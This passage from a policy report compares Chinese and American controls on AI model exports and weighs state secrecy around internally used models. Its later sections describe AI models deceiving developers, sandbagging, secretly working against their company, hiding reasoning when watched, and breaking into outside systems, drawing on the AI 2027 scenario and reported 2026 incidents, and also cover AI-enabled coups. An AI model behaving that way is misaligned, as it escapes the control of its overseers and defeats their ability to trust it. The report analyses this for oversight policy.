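| Through an app, a website or their own software's requests to the developer | Not a technology export |
| As a small version that runs on their own device | Not a technology export |
| By downloading published weights | Automatic licence for the developer |
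| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence needed, which can be automatic |
| On other computers abroad | Licence needed |

The ministry counts a transfer as an export only if restricted technology moves from China to another country, so a customer in Bengaluru who asks a hosted model to correct a spreadsheet formula has not received an export. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position in its June order to Anthropic.

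This approach is better suited to protecting technology than to preventing misuse. A foreign criminal could rent a Chinese model over the internet and use its hacking ability without anyone exporting anything. It is also unclear whether a general model that is good at finding flaws, such as Zhipu's GLM-5.3, would count as flaw-finding technology. Lawyers who helped assess the draft say companies want clearer instructions on how to apply the rules.

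The catalogue is still a draft, but since 16 October companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any technology on it. Exports already under way must be registered too. Companies must report the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. The duty applies when a company sells the technology, licenses it abroad or comes under foreign control. Each company has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

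DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week. The announcement requires only registration, not approval, although Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, describes them as cleared to take their models abroad. According to *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, MiniMax's registration covers the open release and overseas licensing of some recent and forthcoming models. The founder of an AI start-up told 财联社 that smaller companies had previously guessed what was legal and held back abroad to be safe.

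### Meta and Manus

The export catalogue would not by itself stop a foreign company from buying a Chinese developer and hiring its staff. Beijing used a different power to order the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up whose AI agent carries out multistep tasks such as research. Manus had Chinese founders but moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta completed the purchase that December for about $2 billion, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

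On 8 January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine Meta's acquisition of Manus. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* describes the question as whether an AI team and its know-how can count as a technology export. Officials did not have to answer that question, because on 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase under its rules for reviewing foreign investment and ordered the parties to reverse it. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) calls this probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector since those rules took effect in 2021.

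The rules are public, but the agency announced its decision in one line and gave no reasons, as Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) notes. The most likely reason is loss of technology. Manus did not train frontier models and ran its agent partly on Anthropic's Claude, so the sale did not give Meta a dangerous new model. Meta had also promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). This might reassure Americans worried about Chinese influence, but to officials in Beijing it meant the company would leave permanently.

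The order came four months after the sale, when it was already hard to reverse. Capital Brief reports that Manus employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, that Meta had begun building the agent into its own tools, and that earlier investors, including Tencent, had been paid. Officials could learn of a similar case sooner under the new registration duty, because it applies when a foreign entity comes to own or control technology in China. For a company like Manus, that might be when it moves abroad, before any buyer appears.

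### Travel limits and private guidance

Two of China's controls, one of them travel restrictions, are known only from press reports. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters' sources, reports that in March 2026 officials called Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for questioning and then prevented them from leaving the country. Chinese law lets government departments stop citizens from leaving if their departure could harm national security, but officials published no order against the two founders.

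Limits on other AI staff are less well documented. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand over their passports. The reported measures aim to prevent the loss of technology, since a researcher can share training methods from memory while abroad. American deemed-export rules address the same problem differently, by restricting the technology that foreign employees may receive.

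The other unpublished control is private guidance to companies. In the summer of 2026 the Commerce Ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) on restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The discussions covered both open and closed models. Officials also considered treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences and limiting who could fund AI start-ups. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026), a summary of the Reuters report, adds that any limits might apply only to future models, or never take effect.

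The October draft is much milder than those ideas, at least for open models, and the companies may have helped soften it. The lawyers who took part in the assessment said officials had changed the technical criteria since an early version and accepted many of the companies' concerns. This account comes from a state-linked outlet that wants the policy to look reasonable, but it fits the Reuters report that officials were consulting companies in private.

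### Why Beijing allows open weights

The October draft treats open release favourably. Publishing the weights of a restricted model would need only an automatic licence, which the ministry says companies could get almost as soon as they apply. Models in the banned category, such as those trained on core data, presumably would not qualify, because the automatic licence applies only to restricted technology. Technology that a company has already published would need no licence. Xi Jinping also called for encouraging open source and sharing in a speech at the 2026 World AI Conference.

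Beijing has several reasons to favour openness. Open models help spread AI through the domestic economy, since a factory or local government can adapt a free model without paying its developer for each use. Chinese companies can also build on each other's work, which matters more when American controls limit their supply of chips. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which aims to spread AI across industry and public services, supports open-source development.

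Open weights also help Chinese companies sell abroad. A foreign bank that won't send customer data to servers in China may still run a Chinese model on its own computers, and may later pay the developer for support or a stronger model. Worldwide use of Chinese models also gives Beijing influence over technical standards. The ministry presents open sharing as help for developing countries and promises easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

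The state broadcaster's commentary also makes a security argument for public weights. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer. If the weights are public, researchers and governments around the world can look for dangers themselves, and safety does not depend on a few leading companies. The argument is sound for testing, but it does not address the objection that attackers can download the same weights and remove the safeguards.

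Beijing probably thought it had little to lose from openness while Chinese models were several months behind. A developer that publishes a weaker model gives its rivals little they don't already have. Beijing would have more to lose if Chinese developers caught up, because they would then be giving away methods and abilities that American companies lack. The automatic licence would allow Beijing to change its policy, since companies would still have to apply and the ministry could make the licence harder to get without setting up a new system.

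### Are Chinese developers closing their models?

Some Chinese companies already keep their best models closed, but there is little sign that the state made them do so. In September 2025, Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, only through hosted access, while continuing to publish smaller Qwen models. ByteDance has also kept its leading models closed. Both decisions came well before the 2026 meetings, and both companies sell access to hosted models, so a commercial motive is enough to explain the decisions.

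In August 2026, Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, for reasons that had more to do with security. Zhipu had reportedly attended the Commerce Ministry's meetings a month earlier, so officials may have influenced the delay, but nobody has reported that they ordered it. Anthropic, by comparison, withheld Mythos Preview for months.

Moonshot and DeepSeek have continued to publish their work openly. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, the same month that Reuters reported the talks. On 20 October, four days after the ministries announced the draft, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its models, according to a headline carried with 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026).

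### Comparison with the United States

In both China and the United States, more than one agency is involved in these decisions. China's written rules divide the work more clearly, although any of the bodies involved can give private guidance. In the United States, the Commerce Department, the NSA and the White House all have a role, and companies were unsure in June which was in charge.

China has published more of its proposed rules for releasing models than the Trump administration has. The October draft gives technical thresholds and was open for comment, while the NSA's benchmark is classified and the White House framework remains unpublished. But the one-line Manus order explained less than Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which at least named a danger. Both governments dealt privately with the companies concerned before the public knew what either government was considering.

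On paper, China's technology export regulations allow a company that objects to a licensing decision to ask for an official review or sue. The American export-control act of 2018, by contrast, exempts most decisions from the ordinary law under which courts review government agencies, though companies can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. For foreign takeovers, China's Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final, whereas an American appeals court ruled in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it.

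In practice, American companies are in a much stronger position than Chinese ones to challenge their government. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and a developer that sues a ministry may need the same officials' approval for its next product. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won in one of two courts, while its executives continued to criticise the government in public. But Anthropic negotiated over the June order instead of suing.

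### Does each country use the other's restrictions to justify its own?

When China's Commerce Ministry explained the October draft, it said, without naming the United States, that all the major economies already controlled exports of AI, medical and solar technology to some degree, and that China was following international practice. It added that the draft was not aimed at any country. Reuters reported in July that concern about American models such as Mythos had strengthened Beijing's wish to protect its own models. The concern is about both American capability and American secrecy, and Reuters did not separate the two.

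The June order against Anthropic may not have influenced the Chinese draft. According to the state-linked commentary, officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, possibly before Lutnick sent his letter on 12 June.

The commentary also criticises the American Diffusion Rule for treating countries differently, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei for proposing that democracies jointly control the supply of AI technology. It argues that China's rules, by contrast, depend on objective technical measures and not on who the customer is. That is only partly true, because the draft promises easier exports among members of the organisation that China proposed.

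American officials have justified their restrictions by pointing to Chinese spying, military intelligence and distillation. There is no clear public case of them citing China's own limits on exporting models. If anything, China's openness has helped opponents of restriction in Washington, who warn of losing customers to Chinese models. That warning would be much weaker if Beijing began refusing licences for open releases. American officials could then also make the same argument about international practice that China's Commerce Ministry made in October.

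## What would state secrecy do during an intelligence explosion?

The US and Chinese governments have mostly tried to control models that companies build to sell. An intelligence explosion would be a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. During one, a company could also use its best models to design their successors, and its government might want nobody else to have that help. Some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion within a few years and think the state will respond with secrecy.

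### Why the incentive to withhold grows

While a model is only a good programming assistant, selling access to it is usually worth the computing power required. Once the model can do most of a researcher's job, a month of its work might bring the next model forward by several months, and its developer may value that more than the sales. A release would also let competitors rent the model to speed up their own research.

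Governments have a further reason to withhold such a model, because a short lead would contain more progress. Suppose a Chinese developer reaches every stage two months after an American one, and AI makes research *m* times as fast as people could manage alone. In those two months the American company does 2 × *m* months of ordinary research, which is the size of its lead. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast written as a story, suggest how *m* might grow:

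| Date in the scenario | Research speed (*m*) | Ordinary research in a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 3 months |
| January 2027 | 3 | 6 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | 20 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 50 months |

These speeds apply only to improvements in algorithms, the methods used to train and run models. About half of AI progress comes from using more computing power, which AI research doesn't speed up in the scenario, so making algorithmic progress ten times as fast makes overall progress only about five times as fast. The lead could also grow in calendar time if the rival had too few chips. In the scenario, AI makes Chinese research ten times as fast and American research 25 times as fast in August 2027.

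A restriction on releasing a model that is good at AI research could last indefinitely, because its purpose would be to protect the country's lead in AI. Officials who worry about losing that lead could always find a reason to delay release.

### How much AI research does AI do already?

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* reports that Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter as they had on average before 2025. Research has sped up much less, because researchers also have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to finish. In August Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*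 (2026).

Claude is also getting better at deciding what to try. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) compares several estimates of how much AI speeds up programming, which differ widely. An experiment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about four times as fast, which is probably too high. Kokotajlo estimates a twofold speed-up.

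Leading companies also have better models than the public does. In early 2026 their unreleased models were about two months ahead, according to the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. Much of this gap comes from ordinary preparation, since engineers need weeks to add safeguards and make a model cheaper to run. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later.

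*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding and for generating training data, but that the company has no plans to release it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broad index of abilities, Model 2 was ahead by only about a month of normal progress.

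This looks like the pattern the forecasters feared, in which a company keeps the model that is best at research and sells a different one, but there may be a more ordinary explanation. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release, and it released other strong models in the autumn. Mowshowitz thinks the company might also be worried about misuse or about helping competitors. No public evidence suggests that officials asked it to keep Model 2 internal.

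The government would have had trouble controlling Model 2 with its existing measures. The June order against Anthropic named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not their successors, so a foreign employee barred from Mythos 5 could still have used a stronger successor. Trump's executive order mentions models under development, but its 30-day access period starts from a planned release to partners. A company that plans no release might never have to decide whether to take part.

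### Three forecasts of how states would respond

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" is the best-known forecast of a government AI project. Aschenbrenner thought AI could plausibly match human AI researchers by 2027. Many copies working together might then make a decade of progress in a year or less and produce superintelligence, AI far better than people at all mental work. Because superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, Aschenbrenner expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, in a secure facility for classified work, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary (2024).

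*AI 2027* tells a similar story in more detail. Its authors, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for these events, although most of them thought a later date more likely than not. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain:

1. In January 2027 OpenBrain keeps its new model, Agent-2, for its own research. Only a small team, the company's leaders, a few dozen officials and a number of Chinese spies know what it can do.
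2. In February China steals the weights in under two hours, with help from an insider. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team.
3. In May the company's Pentagon contract requires security clearances. Some foreigners lose their jobs or are sidelined, and so do employees sympathetic to AI safety, whom managers suspect might become whistleblowers. British testers learn nothing, because their agreement covers only models meant for outside use.
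4. In August officials wiretap employees. They also draft plans to give OpenBrain its competitors' data centres and to bomb China's.
5. In September safety researchers find signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company.
6. In October a whistleblower gives their memo to the *New York Times*. The government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

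The public still gets some AI in this story, because OpenBrain releases a cheaper, weaker version of its best model when competitors catch up in July. The systems that do the research stay secret, and their most important users are other AI systems.

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue instead that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence. It would spy on the project, then sabotage it through insiders or cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres if that failed. Since every power knows this, each has a reason not to try to build superintelligence. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They warn that an American Manhattan Project for AI, though meant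 to survive such attacks, would provoke them.

The two 2025 forecasts disagree about whether sabotage works. In *AI 2027*, the United States launches cyberattacks in revenge for the theft but does little damage, because China has already isolated its main data centre from outside networks. If that is realistic, the threat of cyberattack would deter nobody, leaving only the threat of bombing. In either case, secrecy makes deterrence harder, because a state that can't see how far its rival has got may attack over a false alarm or wait until it is too late.

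### How the forecasts have done

Most of the dates have not arrived yet, so part of this comparison concerns early signs:

| Forecast | Predicted date | Events to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China obtains key American AI breakthroughs (Aschenbrenner) | By June 2026 | No public proof, though a theft could stay secret |
| Government AGI project (Aschenbrenner) | 2027 or 2028 | None announced |
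| AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster (*AI 2027*) | Early 2026 | Anthropic reports a significant speed-up, probably less than double |
| China starts merging its AI developers (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2026 | Developers remain separate, and several publish their weights |
| Pentagon expands its contracts with the leading developer (*AI 2027*) | Late 2026 | Pentagon blacklists Anthropic |
| Best model kept for internal research (*AI 2027*) | January 2027 | Model 2, a smaller advance than Agent-2 |
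| China steals a frontier model's weights (*AI 2027*) | February 2027 | No known case |
| Clearances for AI company staff (*AI 2027*) | May 2027 | NSA considers them for cryptography work |

Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports Aschenbrenner's forecast of leaks within 12 to 24 months. The forecast is almost impossible to check, because a spy service that had obtained something important would keep quiet about it. Linwei Ding's less important thefts from Google can't confirm it, since they happened before Aschenbrenner's essay came out.

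The forecasters have predicted technology better than government action. *AI 2027* put the best Chinese models about six months behind, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. Its American officials take no major action until after the theft in February 2027, but the real government took two models offline in June 2026. Officials were worried about hacking and foreign military intelligence, and AI research played little part in the decision. The request that British testers wait for new models also came eight months before the testers in the scenario were left out, and for a different reason.

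Revenue is another difference. *AI 2027* gave OpenBrain $35 billion in revenue for 2026, while Anthropic was on course in August for $65 billion a year. Taking the best models off the market would therefore cost a real company more than it costs OpenBrain, so the company should want to keep selling them for longer.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. They conceded that "China Wakes Up", the chapter in which Beijing merges its developers, had not come true. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the security level the story gives OpenBrain by mid-2026, a level that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff.

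The AI Futures Project's forecasts now focus on the "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update gives a simple way to estimate such a date, which assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate, where *u* is the speed-up from AI. Kokotajlo estimates that *u* was 2 in August 2026, that the doubling time is five months, and that an automated coder requires *u* = 20. Growing *u* − 1 from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

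The answer depends heavily on today's speed-up, which nobody has measured well. With the same doubling time, the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported gives September 2027, while the top of METR's range gives May 2029. These dates also assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so they leave out the government intervention that *AI 2027* was partly about.

Other forecasters have moved towards this view. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government action to slow progress, wrote a year later that many of the specific predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality". Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 for artificial general intelligence is still early by most standards. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* compares it with forecasts on the site Metaculus, where users in February 2026 gave a 25% chance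 of artificial general intelligence by 2029 and 50% by 2033.

### Fewer people to notice a fault

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A hidden fault in a public model may harm its users. If a model does AI research, a hidden fault can also pass to its successor, because the older model writes the code, produces training data and grades the new model's answers. If the company keeps the older model secret, fewer people can catch the fault before that happens.

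*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which only a few people know that an AI may be deceiving its developers. Agent-3 sometimes lies to look good, and after further training the researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. It then supervises the training of Agent-4, which is cleverer and learns what Agent-3 will approve. Researchers get their first clue when they add random noise to Agent-4 and it gets better at some safety tasks, as if it had been holding back. The few people who know about this have to weigh it against the risk of losing a two-month lead over a Chinese rival.

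Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that outside researchers understand internally used systems least of all, and that a scheming model could use its role in the research process to shape its successors unnoticed. The law does little to address these problems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that most legal duties begin when a company releases a model, and that although public criticism often pushes companies to fix problems, the public can't criticise a model it doesn't know about.

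Events in 2026 support the concern about detection. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while trying to complete a task. According to *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), Hugging Face noticed the break-in days before OpenAI realised that its own model was responsible. Anthropic's models also accessed the systems of three outside organisations. Mowshowitz notes that Claude had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that Anthropic discovered this only when the OpenAI incident prompted it to review its records.

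Companies are also less sure what their best models can do. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It said it was less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "less monitorable" when it released the model in September, and Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that the model had shown signs of concealing its reasoning when it detected that someone was watching.

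Ordinary customers would not fill this gap by themselves, because someone using a model to correct a spreadsheet is unlikely to discover that it does poor safety research on purpose. Secrecy would do more harm by excluding independent researchers who could run their own experiments on the model and critics who could question the company's interpretation of the results.

### Secrecy and the concentration of power

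In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought consider what people might do with a model that nobody else has. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that did these people's work would remove that obstacle if they obeyed one leader. Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers: AI workers openly loyal to the head of a state or company, hidden loyalties trained into a model, and a small group's exclusive access to abilities such as hacking and military planning.

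Secrecy makes each of these easier. Outsiders can't look for hidden loyalties in a model they can't examine, and rival institutions can't prepare for abilities they haven't heard of. A government that moved all the best research into a single project would also remove competitors able to build a model of similar strength. In *AI 2027*, officials consider transferring other companies' data centres to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

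In the same story, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down after employees protest. The protest works because the company still needs some of its employees. But AI already does most of the research by then, so a later protest might do the company little harm, and this check on the government might not last.

State control could also reduce the danger. A company whose private model can plan better than any government is a threat too, and elected officials at least have to answer to voters and courts. Forethought's argument therefore applies as much to a chief executive with sole control of such a model as to a president.

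### What secrecy could gain

The risk of theft is the strongest reason for secrecy. A rival that stole a research model could use it to build better ones. The America First Policy Institute adds that if the US government had no access to the stolen model, the thief would have better hacking tools than the people defending American infrastructure. In *AI 2027*, tighter security eventually works. China steals Agent-2 but not Agent-3, and after losing its last spy it has to train its own models with far fewer chips.

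Secrecy might also slow the race, since an impressive public launch encourages competitors and helps them raise money to match it. But this only works if rivals don't find out about the model. In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence knows about Agent-2 from the start, while British testers, most of Congress and the public do not, so the secrecy mainly keeps the model from people who might have asked for more caution.

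The most hopeful argument for secrecy is that a secure lead gives a developer time to be careful. A developer two months ahead could spend one month testing its model and still be ahead. *AI 2027* has two endings that start from the same lead. In one, the Oversight Committee slows down, and the company brings in outside safety researchers and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. In the other, the committee presses on and eventually loses control of the AI. A longer lead makes it less risky to slow down, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will, and a secret project has fewer people inside it who would argue for stopping.

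### Who could oversee a secret project?

Telling the government is the simplest remedy. The America First Policy Institute suggests extending the voluntary review to unreleased models, requiring companies to give agencies access as soon as a model beats their previous best, or having companies report regularly on what their models can do. Under any of these, officials would have learned about Model 2 early. But the reports would go to the NSA, the Treasury and other parts of the executive branch, which already disclose little. Whitford (2026) found in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that companies and policy groups were worried about this in July. Reporting only to the executive branch would help prevent theft but would not protect against a president who misused the model.

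Legislators are a better check on that danger. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Treasury Secretary Bessent in August to ask how well companies protect unreleased models and when AI will greatly accelerate research. He requested a staff briefing within 60 days. The original FRONTIER Act would have required larger developers to publish quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Congress's intelligence committees, which already oversee secret programmes, could review details too dangerous to publish. Members would need expert staff with clearances, since a committee that hears only from the company and the agency can't easily tell when both are wrong.

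Outside auditors can supply some of that expertise. METR, for example, reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the private material it received, including passages missing from the public version, an internal review and some results of monitoring for faster research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the text. An auditor can therefore see secret material, disagree in public and have some effect without revealing that material.

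The arrangement depended on Anthropic's consent. A trust that helps govern the company can order an outside review of its risk reports, but Mowshowitz says the trust did not order one for the August report, which covered Model 2. Blumenthal's office wants independent audits to be mandatory. In a classified project, auditors would also need clearances, and the agency running the project could withdraw the clearance of any auditor who caused trouble. Congress could reduce this risk by letting auditors report directly to its committees and by giving someone outside the project the final decision on their clearances.

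Whistleblowers matter most when the other checks fail, as in *AI 2027*, where the public first hears of Agent-4 from a leak. California's 2025 law protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Federal law gives intelligence staff and contractors a route to Congress through an inspector general, but an engineer at an AI company may not know whether it covers a concern about a model's honesty. A law covering such concerns would have to name officials with clearances who can receive the report, and it would have to protect the engineer's job and security clearance. Otherwise the engineer must either stay silent or go to the press, which could expose the secrets along with the danger.
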